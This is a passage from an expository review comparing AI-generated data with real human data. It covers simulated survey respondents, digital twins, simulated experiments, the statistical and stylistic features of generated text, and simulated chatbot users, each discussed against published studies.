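The confident priors were worse in three of the six comparisons. For heart disease, all three models gave their confident set the higher weight (60% or 65%), but the cautious set did better for two of them. ChatGPT's cautious priors for heart disease did badly because they were so wide that they contained almost no information.

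The data may explain some of the disagreement. In the heart dataset, 46% of the people had the disease, far more than in the general population, and age had a surprisingly weak effect. In this type of analysis, including too many sick people would by itself change only the baseline risk, not the effect of age, but a hospital's patients can also differ from the public in other ways. None of the priors significantly improved predictions. Both datasets were large enough to outweigh them, so the experiment provides little evidence about small datasets, where a prior matters most.

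### Why the tables can still look realistic

A language model can generate data with a realistic general structure and still get the specific rates in a population wrong. Low scores on official statistics are therefore compatible with the finding by Jagadish and colleagues that Claude 2's tables resembled real ones. The benchmark did not include Claude 2, but even a score of zero would not have contradicted that finding.

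Jagadish and colleagues compared histograms over thousands of tasks, so errors in individual tasks could cancel out. For example, if features have a correlation of 0.1 in real food data and 0.5 in real vehicle data, a generator that swapped the two values would get both datasets wrong and still match the histogram perfectly. The benchmark compares each rate with its own official figure, so errors cannot cancel this way.

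Getting the direction of an effect right is also enough to make a single table look plausible. In the example with three age groups, the model's estimates were 20%, 30% and 35%. A table generated from them would have an overall rate of 28%, close to the real 30%, and the risk would rise with age, as it does in the real data. But the oldest group would have less than twice the risk of the youngest, when the real ratio is five to one.

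## Simulated survey answers and experiments compared with human results

Researchers and companies use language models to estimate what people think and how they would react to a message or a policy. A simulated respondent is a model that answers survey questions as a person described in the prompt. This description, or persona, might be of a 54-year-old woman who lives in a small town, left school at 16 and works in a shop. Having the model answer as each of a thousand personas taken from a real survey produces data in the same format as the survey's own. Researchers call this silicon sampling.

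A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on one real person. A language model receives that person's earlier answers, in its prompt or through training, and predicts how they would answer other questions. Researchers can then compare the twin's answers with the person's own. A demographic persona has no single human counterpart, because many people fit the same description and disagree with one another.

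### Early results

Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 personas based on participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Wang (2026) reports in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that the correlations between the simulated answers resembled those between the human answers on a set of political questions. This property became known as algorithmic fidelity. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* quotes a definition of it as the ability to "emulate response distributions from a wide variety of human subgroups".

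Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with the same survey and reached much more cautious conclusions. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. Regression coefficients, which estimate how much an answer changes with one characteristic, such as age, when the others stay the same, also differed from the human ones. Social scientists often care more about these coefficients than about averages. Wang reports that adding a person's party and ideology to the persona reduced the errors, but that demographic details then added little. The early success may therefore be due in large part to the choice of questions, since a person's party predicts much of how they answer questions about politics.

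### Totals across many surveys

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, from more than 130 countries. The models had to predict what share of a population chose each option. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q)/TVD(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q is the prediction, U is an even split and TVD is the total variation distance. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are themselves evenly split. If 70% of people say yes, a prediction of 60% scores 50 and a prediction of 95% scores −25, so the score punishes overconfidence.

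Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored 40.8, the highest of 45 models. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting an even split of answers. Larger models did better, and scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Current models would therefore probably score higher, though letting models reason for longer did not help.

Instruction tuning improved predictions for questions on which people mostly agree and worsened them for questions on which they are divided. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that tuned models are better at following the instruction to predict a group's answers but put too much probability on a few options. The comparison also mixes two methods, since the tuned models wrote out percentages while the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly.

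Accurate totals for separate questions are not enough for most social research, which studies how variables are related. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, therefore built a benchmark, SSDataBench, that checks five kinds of pattern:

- the distribution of each variable
- associations between pairs of variables
- predictions of an outcome from several variables
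- the order of events in people's lives
- how that order relates to people's other characteristics

One study compared data from 15 models with seven real datasets. Three of the datasets, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, each covered a population at a single point in time. The other four, including the British study Understanding Society, followed the same people over time.

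When the prompts contained little information about each person, the models tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types. The resulting data might include many people who study, find a job, marry and have children in that order, but few who return to college at 35 or remarry. Xie and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that training on social science data makes the output significantly more realistic. Similarly, in an experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, fine-tuning on real survey answers restored a human level of variety. But Plečko and colleagues got mostly disappointing results when they trained models on stories about survey participants, so the form of the training data may matter.

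In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, published a test of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has a stake in the result because its business is interviewing people, and it believes on principle that polls should ask real people. However, several of its findings match those of academic studies.

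A simulation's accuracy on familiar questions can overstate its accuracy on others. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested simulated respondents for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. The simulation was within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. Errors reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval so often that typical results may be in a model's training data, but companies usually pay for surveys on questions without a published answer.

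Adding simulated respondents hardly reduces the error. When Morris and colleagues raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With random samples of real people of the same sizes, the standard error of a 50% share would fall from 2.2 points to 0.7. A larger simulated sample reduces chance variation but not the model's systematic errors, because every respondent comes from the same model.

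New elections test simulated polls against results that no model could have memorised. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean square), compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. The gap is fairly small for a method that doesn't interview anyone, though a state's past results already predict its vote quite well.

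### What a country's name contributes

Simulated averages can be roughly right even if the model doesn't use the respondents' characteristics. Wang tested this on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, with 685 people from each of 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, received personas built from 20 characteristics, including education, income and political orientation.

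For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the real and simulated averages of the 30 countries. The median correlation across questions was 0.44 for Qwen. Pooling all the questions gave 0.82, but this figure is inflated. Averages on a scale from 0 to 10 are usually higher than averages on a scale from 1 to 4 in both real and simulated data, so pooled results correlate even if the simulated answers don't capture any differences between countries.

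Almost all of the agreement with the human results came from naming the country. When the persona included only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52, and giving the country alone produced the same figure. Political and socioeconomic information tended to make the country rankings slightly worse. Wang concludes that the model's answers reflect a single assumption about everyone from a country, with little adjustment for the individual.

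A much simpler method, averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours, did better than the simulation. It gave a correlation of 0.55 and differed from the country's own average by 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the simulation. It requires real survey data from the neighbours, which are often available.

Some of the simulation's errors came from the answer format. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the simulated country ranking was nearly the reverse of the real one, with a correlation of −0.82. The prompt gave a range of numbers without explaining them, and on this question a lower number meant stronger agreement. Of the 11 questions with reversed rankings, ten had scales that ran in this unexpected direction. When Wang described both ends of the scale in words, these questions no longer did systematically worse than the others. Without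 that second test, a researcher might have blamed the model's representation of European attitudes for errors that came mainly from the unexplained scale.

Clearer scales improved predictions about individuals much less. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers did not exceed 0.03 for any combination of model and prompt in the main experiment. On the 22 questions used to test the format, it rose from 0.01 to 0.08. A regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21 on the full set, so the personas contained useful information that the models did not use. Wang ran the same simulation twice and found that 95% of the variation within countries was random. Larger models might use personal details better than these two.

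### Digital twins and their human counterparts

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a larger model far more information in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, also known as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*. GPT-4.1 received about 128,000 characters on each person, covering answers to 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic choices. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their digital twins, and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

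They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Choosing the midpoint every time would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. Some earlier studies instead divided a twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduced their own answers later. People in the same panel scored 0.817 in an earlier test of this, so the twins would reach 92% by this measure and random answers 77%.

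Correlation is more informative than accuracy because it shows how well the twins capture differences between people. The average correlation across the outcomes was 0.197. Twins given only 14 demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.145 and an accuracy of 0.746, according to a news report, InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026). On one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907, so reporting accuracy alone would have missed most of the improvement.

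The twins were more useful for predicting differences between people than for estimating averages. To match the twins' correlation using XGBoost, a standard prediction method, a researcher would need to run the actual study with about 180 people. But the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues liken this to the error from asking about ten random people, but they treat an average absolute error as a root-mean-square error. Correcting this reduces the estimate to about five people. The detailed personal information did not make the twins' averages more accurate.

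The twins' answers also varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. According to InternetUA, the twins also made more rational choices than their human counterparts, trusted other people more and reported spending less time on TikTok and Netflix. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out in an average, which may explain why the averages were so poor.

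Researchers disagree about how much individual accuracy matters. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) points out that, by design, individual accuracy is not the central test in SSDataBench. This is reasonable for data meant to describe a population, since a simulation could get every distribution and relationship right without predicting what any particular person would say. But a digital twin is supposed to represent a particular person, so it has to be tested on individual accuracy.

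### Too little variety and exaggerated group differences

Pew found exaggerated differences between groups, while many other studies found too little variety. Both can be true of the same data, because the variance of an answer has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

If a share p of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p). Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another group of equal size answer yes, but a simulation gives 10% and 90%.

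| | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first group | 40% | 10% |
| Yes in the second group | 60% | 90% |
| Yes overall | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simulated data match the real total share and total variance exactly. But the gap between the groups is 80 points instead of 20, and answers within each group are much more alike. Group membership explains 4% of the variance in the real answers and 64% in the simulated ones. A regression on the simulated data would give a coefficient four times too large. This kind of error may be one reason the coefficients in the study by Bisbee and colleagues were inaccurate.

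*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that the same process produces both good totals and poor predictions for individuals. If a model gives each persona the answer that seems typical of such a person, the errors for different groups can cancel in the total, as they do in the table. Docking and colleagues suggested much the same about generated patients, who were too often prototypical cases of their disease.

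*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models made gaps between groups two to four times too large compared with real surveys. On up to 41% of questions about values, the models produced a difference between groups that did not exist in the human data.

Simulated group differences can also be too small. In Wang's experiment, the standard deviation of simulated answers was about 0.6 times that of human answers, and the spread of country averages was only 0.28 times the real spread. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others.

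Sharpening can produce both errors. Sampling at a temperature of 0.2 raises the odds of each answer to the fifth power, and preference tuning can have a similar effect. This widens the gap between groups on opposite sides of 50%. If 40% of one group and 60% of another say yes, the shares become 12% and 88%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 77. When both groups are well above or well below 50%, they converge on an almost unanimous answer. Shares of 70% and 90%, for example, become 98.6% and almost 100%. Pew's twins showed both exaggerated differences and nearly universal answers, which is consistent with this explanation.

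Sharpening cannot be the whole explanation, because it would keep the groups in the right order if the model's underlying shares were correct. Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. Overall, the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models did not have this average, just as they did not have the baseline that Plečko and colleagues used, but a user who knows it would do better to use it for every group than to rely on the models' answers.

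Errors vary between demographic groups. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which covered media habits such as watching short videos, Gemini's errors differed by 39.5 percentage points between the most overestimated and the most underestimated group. That figure excludes teenagers because the two datasets used different age ranges for them. Simulation may work worst for the hard-to-reach groups that companies often use it to study.

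If sharpening contributes to the problem, asking for probabilities instead of a single answer should help. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) compared the two methods. When simulated respondents had to choose options, 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option received no answers. None were empty when the models gave probabilities, and the totals were more accurate in all eight comparisons that did not limit how many options a respondent could choose. The researchers have a commercial interest in simulated panels, but they warn that accurate totals do not show that a model is simulating individuals.

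### Simulated experiments

In a simulated experiment, researchers show a message to some personas but not to others. The estimated treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. This estimate can be accurate even if the simulated answers are not, provided that the errors are the same in both groups.

The best-known favourable result comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4 to simulate 70 nationally representative US survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. Memorisation cannot explain this, because predictions were just as accurate for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another test, in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of 319 published field experiments. It was less accurate for studies about gender and those outside the West.

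A high correlation shows that a simulation can put effects in roughly the right order, but not that their sizes are right. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a simulation predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every predicted effect is twice its actual size. Peng and colleagues note that language models tend to overestimate effects. Overestimation matters little when choosing the best of several messages, but it matters a lot when deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

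Li and Ji found larger problems in their 62-country climate experiment, which tested 11 interventions. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two simple regressions. Errors are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| | Language models | Regressions | Ratio of average errors |
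|---|---|---|---|
| Error in individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 1.07 |
| Error in treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to real answers, which barely reduced their error on individual answers but halved it for treatment effects. The two measures can differ this much because most of the error in individual answers comes from differences between people. If predictions are typically off by 25 points and a message changes the average answer by 3, a simulation that left out the message would predict individual answers almost as accurately as one that included it, but would miss the entire effect.

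Researchers usually don't know the real effect in advance, so they may choose a prompt by how closely its answers match those of people who received no intervention. In this experiment, they would have chosen a prompt that included examples from similar respondents, which gave the most realistic individual answers for all three models but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. With Claude, the error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason from a psychological theory linking values, beliefs and norms, improved eight of nine effect estimates and had the lowest overall error for every model. But its answers were not consistently more realistic, so a researcher could easily have rejected it.

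Across countries, the correlation between the error in individual answers and the error in effects was only 0.10. Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in total. Simulated effects may therefore be unreliable even in a country where the simulated answers look accurate.

Part of the problem is that simulated people act on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among the real participants but 0.39 among GPT's simulated ones. It rose to 0.75 with the theory-based prompt, even though this prompt gave the best effect estimates overall. The researchers also rewrote three interventions to weaken or reverse their persuasive content. The estimated effects on belief and policy support generally changed in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed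 no consistent pattern. Simulations may therefore be more reliable for testing whether a message changes opinions than whether it changes behaviour.

All three models were small or old by late 2026, and newer ones may estimate effects better. Even then, realistic answers would not be enough to show that the estimated effects are accurate, because different errors affect the realism of answers and the accuracy of effects.

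### Pilot studies and better methods

Defenders of simulation accept many of these results. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that success so far has been limited, but they identify five challenges that they consider tractable. They recommend prompts with more context and fine-tuning on social science data, and argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

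Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, also distinguish exploratory research from research meant to confirm a hypothesis. Adjusting prompts or fine-tuning a model until its answers seem interchangeable with human ones is useful for many exploratory tasks, but it provides no formal statistical guarantee. Confirmatory research needs further steps, such as correcting the simulated answers with a human sample.

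The harm from an inaccurate pilot depends on the decision it informs. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* describes a fairly safe use, in which simulated answers help choose each person's next survey question. If the simulation is wrong, the questions may be less useful, but every recorded answer still comes from a person. Using a pilot to choose which group to study or target is riskier. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a team relying on the models would have chosen the wrong group in half of the cases from the General Social Survey. A later study with real people might not reveal the mistake if it included only the chosen group.

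Attempts to improve simulated answers have had mixed results. Training on social science data looks promising in SSDataBench, and larger models did better in SimBench. Giving digital twins more personal information made them better at capturing differences between individuals but did not improve their averages. Morris and colleagues found no benefit from newer models, combinations of models or live news, and some of these changes made the answers worse. Ratto's results from December 2026 show that leading models were still inaccurate for specific groups.

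A small human survey is often a realistic alternative to simulation. Ivetta (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, concludes that even a small, skewed sample of real people may be more reliable than simulated answers. For a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 100 people has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, below the 6.7-point error that Morris and colleagues found with 5,000 simulated respondents. A sample of 100 is too small to compare many subgroups, but simulations are also least accurate for subgroups.

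## Generated text compared with text people write

Simulated survey respondents mostly choose from fixed options, so researchers can count how often they choose each one. Nearly every email or story is unique, so researchers instead count smaller things that recur, such as words and grammatical constructions, or turn each text into numbers and measure distances between texts.

### Word frequencies

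According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. If the most common word in a collection occurs 60,000 times, the tenth most common should occur about 6,000 times. Heaps' law describes how the number of different words, V, grows with the length of the text, n:

V = K nᵝ, with β below 1.

If β is 0.5, a text has to be four times as long to contain twice as many different words.

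*Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) found that generated text follows both laws only within a narrow range of temperatures. The best temperature was close to 1 for most base models and higher for instruction-tuned ones. This fits the evidence that tuning sharpens a model's distribution, because a higher temperature partly reverses the sharpening.

Following Zipf's law is weak evidence that generated text resembles human writing. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that typing letters and spaces at random produces a similar word-frequency curve.

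Generated text differs from human text more clearly in longer phrases than in single words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million words of human text with eight million from a variety of models. The frequency curves for single words looked much alike, although the human texts contained 122,758 different words and the generated texts only 46,260. The human texts had 89 different four-word sequences for every 100 they contained, while the generated texts had 69. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the human texts. Some of this repetition may come from several models answering the same prompts.

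File compression can also measure repetition, because it replaces repeated strings with shorter codes. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that generated texts compress more than human texts of similar length. Longer generated texts also compressed more than shorter ones, which was not true of the human texts.

### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and film scripts. They gave six models the first 500 words or so of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. They counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. These are some of the largest differences for GPT-4o, where the effect size is the average difference between paired texts in standard deviations:

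| Feature | Example | Rate relative to human text | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she left" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he won surprised us" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Noun formed from a verb or adjective | "development" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by a conjunction | "calm and patient" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. Such words are normal in some novels but odd in a news report.

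The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions differed from those rates much more. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. A classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature separately still identified about 75% of texts correctly when distinguishing a base model's writing from people's. Classifiers that could also use combinations of features did better, which suggests that the base models matched many marginal distributions but not the joint distribution. For tuned models, both kinds of classifier were typically right more than 90% of the time.

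Some difference between a model's continuation and the original text is normal, because human writing also changes within a single text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used the differences between two parts of the same human text as a baseline for 16 models. In English, most models made the writing more informational and less conversational, but hardly changed how narrative it was. Some models reproduced the original style very closely.

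In both of these experiments, the models had a sample of the style to continue. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, instead described the situation, such as a conversation between particular speakers, and let the model work out the style. They compared whole collections with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is

average k(human, human) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(human, generated),

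where k measures how similar two texts are in their grammatical features. The three averages are about equal when both collections come from the same distribution, so the result is close to zero. All seven tuned models that they tested differed from human text in each of five genres, from news to spoken conversation. Decoding cannot explain this, because the researchers used temperature 1 without truncation.

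More variety does not always make text more realistic. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from the New York Times with paragraphs that models wrote for the same headlines. The journalists' grammar was the most varied, followed by that of older base models and then newer tuned models. But with words sorted by their grammatical behaviour, the older models used a wider mix than the journalists. The newer models also tended to avoid specifics such as names and dates. Tuning is a plausible cause of the differences between the two groups of models, but they also differed in age and received different prompts.

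These differences persist in more recent models. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that simple measures of style separate human texts from those of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Variety of vocabulary was the most informative measure for Gemini and the fourth most informative for GPT.

### Detecting generated text

General-purpose models can now detect generated text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 97% of fully generated texts and only one of 9,687 human texts. The total variation distance between the two collections must therefore be at least about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

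High detection accuracy shows that some consistent difference exists, but not how much it matters. Adding the same odd word to every text in a perfect copy of a human collection would also produce a distance close to 1 between the two collections, while leaving nearly everything else intact.

A story's ideas, as well as its wording, can show that a model generated it. When people took a model's ideas and retold the stories in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a model 98% of the time. Rewriting generated stories in a more human style would therefore not make their content typical of human stories.

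### Similar answers within and between models

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

u·v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Across 25 models, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

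Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a similar average of 0.81 within each of 15 newer models. But they argue that answers to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than they resemble an advertisement for a phone case. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above that level among all pairs of answers to the same request, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat themselves, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

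The newer models compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 metaphors. This comparison has been common since antiquity, but nobody knows what share of people would make it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

Although models give such similar answers, their text can still be traced to their developers. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Both results can be true because the similarity of answers was measured with embeddings, which mostly capture topic and meaning. Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different ones, so a model's style barely affected the measure. Two models can choose the same metaphor and still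 word it in recognisably different ways. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also found that reviews by six models formed separate clusters, even though each model was imitating individual human authors.

Using several models should therefore vary a dataset's style more than its ideas. Even the style may vary little if one model was trained on another's outputs. Opus usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude, and Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs.

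### Real and simulated chatbot users

Developers often have a language model write the messages that people might send to a chatbot. They can compare these with real conversations, most notably those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out that the WildChat conversations include ambiguous requests and switches between languages.

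For *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, each with at least four user messages about one task. A model summarised each task, and simulated users then tried to complete it with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. All the simulators were ordinary tuned models except UserLM, which was trained on WildChat to write users' messages. The words per message in this table are calculated from the first two columns.

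| | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Words per message | Error rate | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | 21 | 9.2 | 59 |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 12 | 10.8 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.0 | 418 | 60 | 2.1 | 112 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 72 | 2.0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 131 | 9.9 | 153 |

The tuned models wrote roughly three to six times as many words per message as real users. UserLM wrote fewer, partly because the researchers followed its developers' advice to reject messages longer than 25 words. GPT-5.2 matched the real error rate fairly well, but a grammar checker counted the errors and may have flagged different things in the two sets. The real messages had a less varied vocabulary than the tuned models' messages. Massaro found the opposite for longer texts, so a less varied vocabulary is not always a sign of generated text.

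Simulated users also praised the chatbot much more often than real users did, expressed more joy, and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. The total variation distance between the types of feedback in simulated and real conversations was 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.28 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for UserLM. When the task was a job application, users simulated by GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve a CV, whereas real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit one.

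An invented pair of messages illustrates the difference. A real user might type:

> email to landlord heating broke agin, 3rd time. needs fixing b4 weekend

A model playing the same user might write:

> Hi! Could you help me write a polite but firm email to my landlord? I'm a nurse and live with my young daughter, and our heating has failed for the third time this month. I'd like to request a repair before the weekend. Thank you so much!

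The second message specifies the tone and gives the chatbot useful background. With the first, the chatbot has to guess or ask.

Simulated customers show a similar pattern. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Almost half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, a far higher share than among real customers. Even UserLM put nearly twice as many details, such as identification numbers, into each message as people did. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found real customers more emotional than simulated ones, more direct and often confrontational when a service had failed. Liu and colleagues, however, found simulated chatbot users more emotional than real ones. The kind of emotion probably explains the difference, since the simulated users mostly expressed joy and the real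 customers were often complaining.

Some differences remain unmeasured. The comparison by Liu and colleagues excluded conversations in other languages, so it cannot show how well models imitate people who mix languages. It also did not measure how often people repeat a message. UserLM could not have repeated a message exactly, because the researchers rejected any message identical to an earlier one. They also gave each simulated user a real person's task, so they did not test whether models would choose realistic topics without this help.

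### Judging one message at a time

As with medical records, someone who reads generated messages one at a time can miss errors in the set as a whole. Some people write like the simulated tenant above, but a dataset in which almost everyone does is unrealistic.

Suppose 20% of real messages and 50% of generated messages contain a thank-you. Someone who sees a single message and judges by this feature alone can identify its source correctly at most 65% of the time. A set of 100 real messages will have about 20 thank-yous, give or take 4, and a set of 100 generated messages will have about 50, give or take 5, so someone who counts them can almost always tell the sets apart.

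Detectors can judge a single long text accurately because it contains many clues, but a short message contains few. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had a language model rate how much 998 real WildChat messages and their generated versions resembled a user's writing. The real messages averaged 4.07 and the generated ones 2.94, but the real message scored higher in only 63% of pairs and tied in 25%.

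Reading examples one by one also cannot show what is missing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore measures the recall of simulated behaviour as well as its precision. It found large gaps between real and simulated behaviour across 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Two simulators with different gaps matched real users more closely when combined than either did alone.

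### The model, the tuning and the prompt

Tuning probably explains much of the distinctive style of generated prose, since the base versions of Llama 3 produced text much closer to human writing than the tuned versions did. Tuning may matter even more when models generate user messages. Developers tune models to write an assistant's replies, which are usually polite, complete and correctly spelled, and a model playing a user may still write this way. UserLM's results support this explanation, although it was trained on WildChat, which gave it an advantage on test conversations from the same collection.

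The prompt also affects how closely generated text matches what people write. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a persona written for the task, it wrote 2,102 words per conversation instead of 659. What it revealed about itself also became less like what real users reveal, with the distance between them rising from 0.58 to 0.92. The model seems to have treated the extra details as things to mention, whereas real people don't mention most facts about themselves.

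Rewording a prompt can also increase variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the metaphors that could be classified. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified. Such a prompt may spread answers more evenly across ideas without adding many new ones, as the list prompts did in the sampling experiments.

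### Which differences affect training

Some differences in style may be harmless. If a developer trains a classifier to sort messages by topic and every topic contains the same excess of thank-yous, the excess doesn't help the classifier tell topics apart. But if the developer trains a classifier to detect fraud, using generated examples of fraud and real messages for everything else, it could learn to recognise the language model's style instead of fraud. It would then miss real fraudsters who write nothing like the model.

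Clean, detailed messages may cause problems even without such an imbalance, because they give a system little training in handling spelling mistakes or missing information. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) proposes comparing real and generated examples by how easily a classifier learns them, tracking the probability it assigns to the correct label during training. An example that the classifier labels correctly and confidently from the start probably adds little to its training, however natural the text looks.

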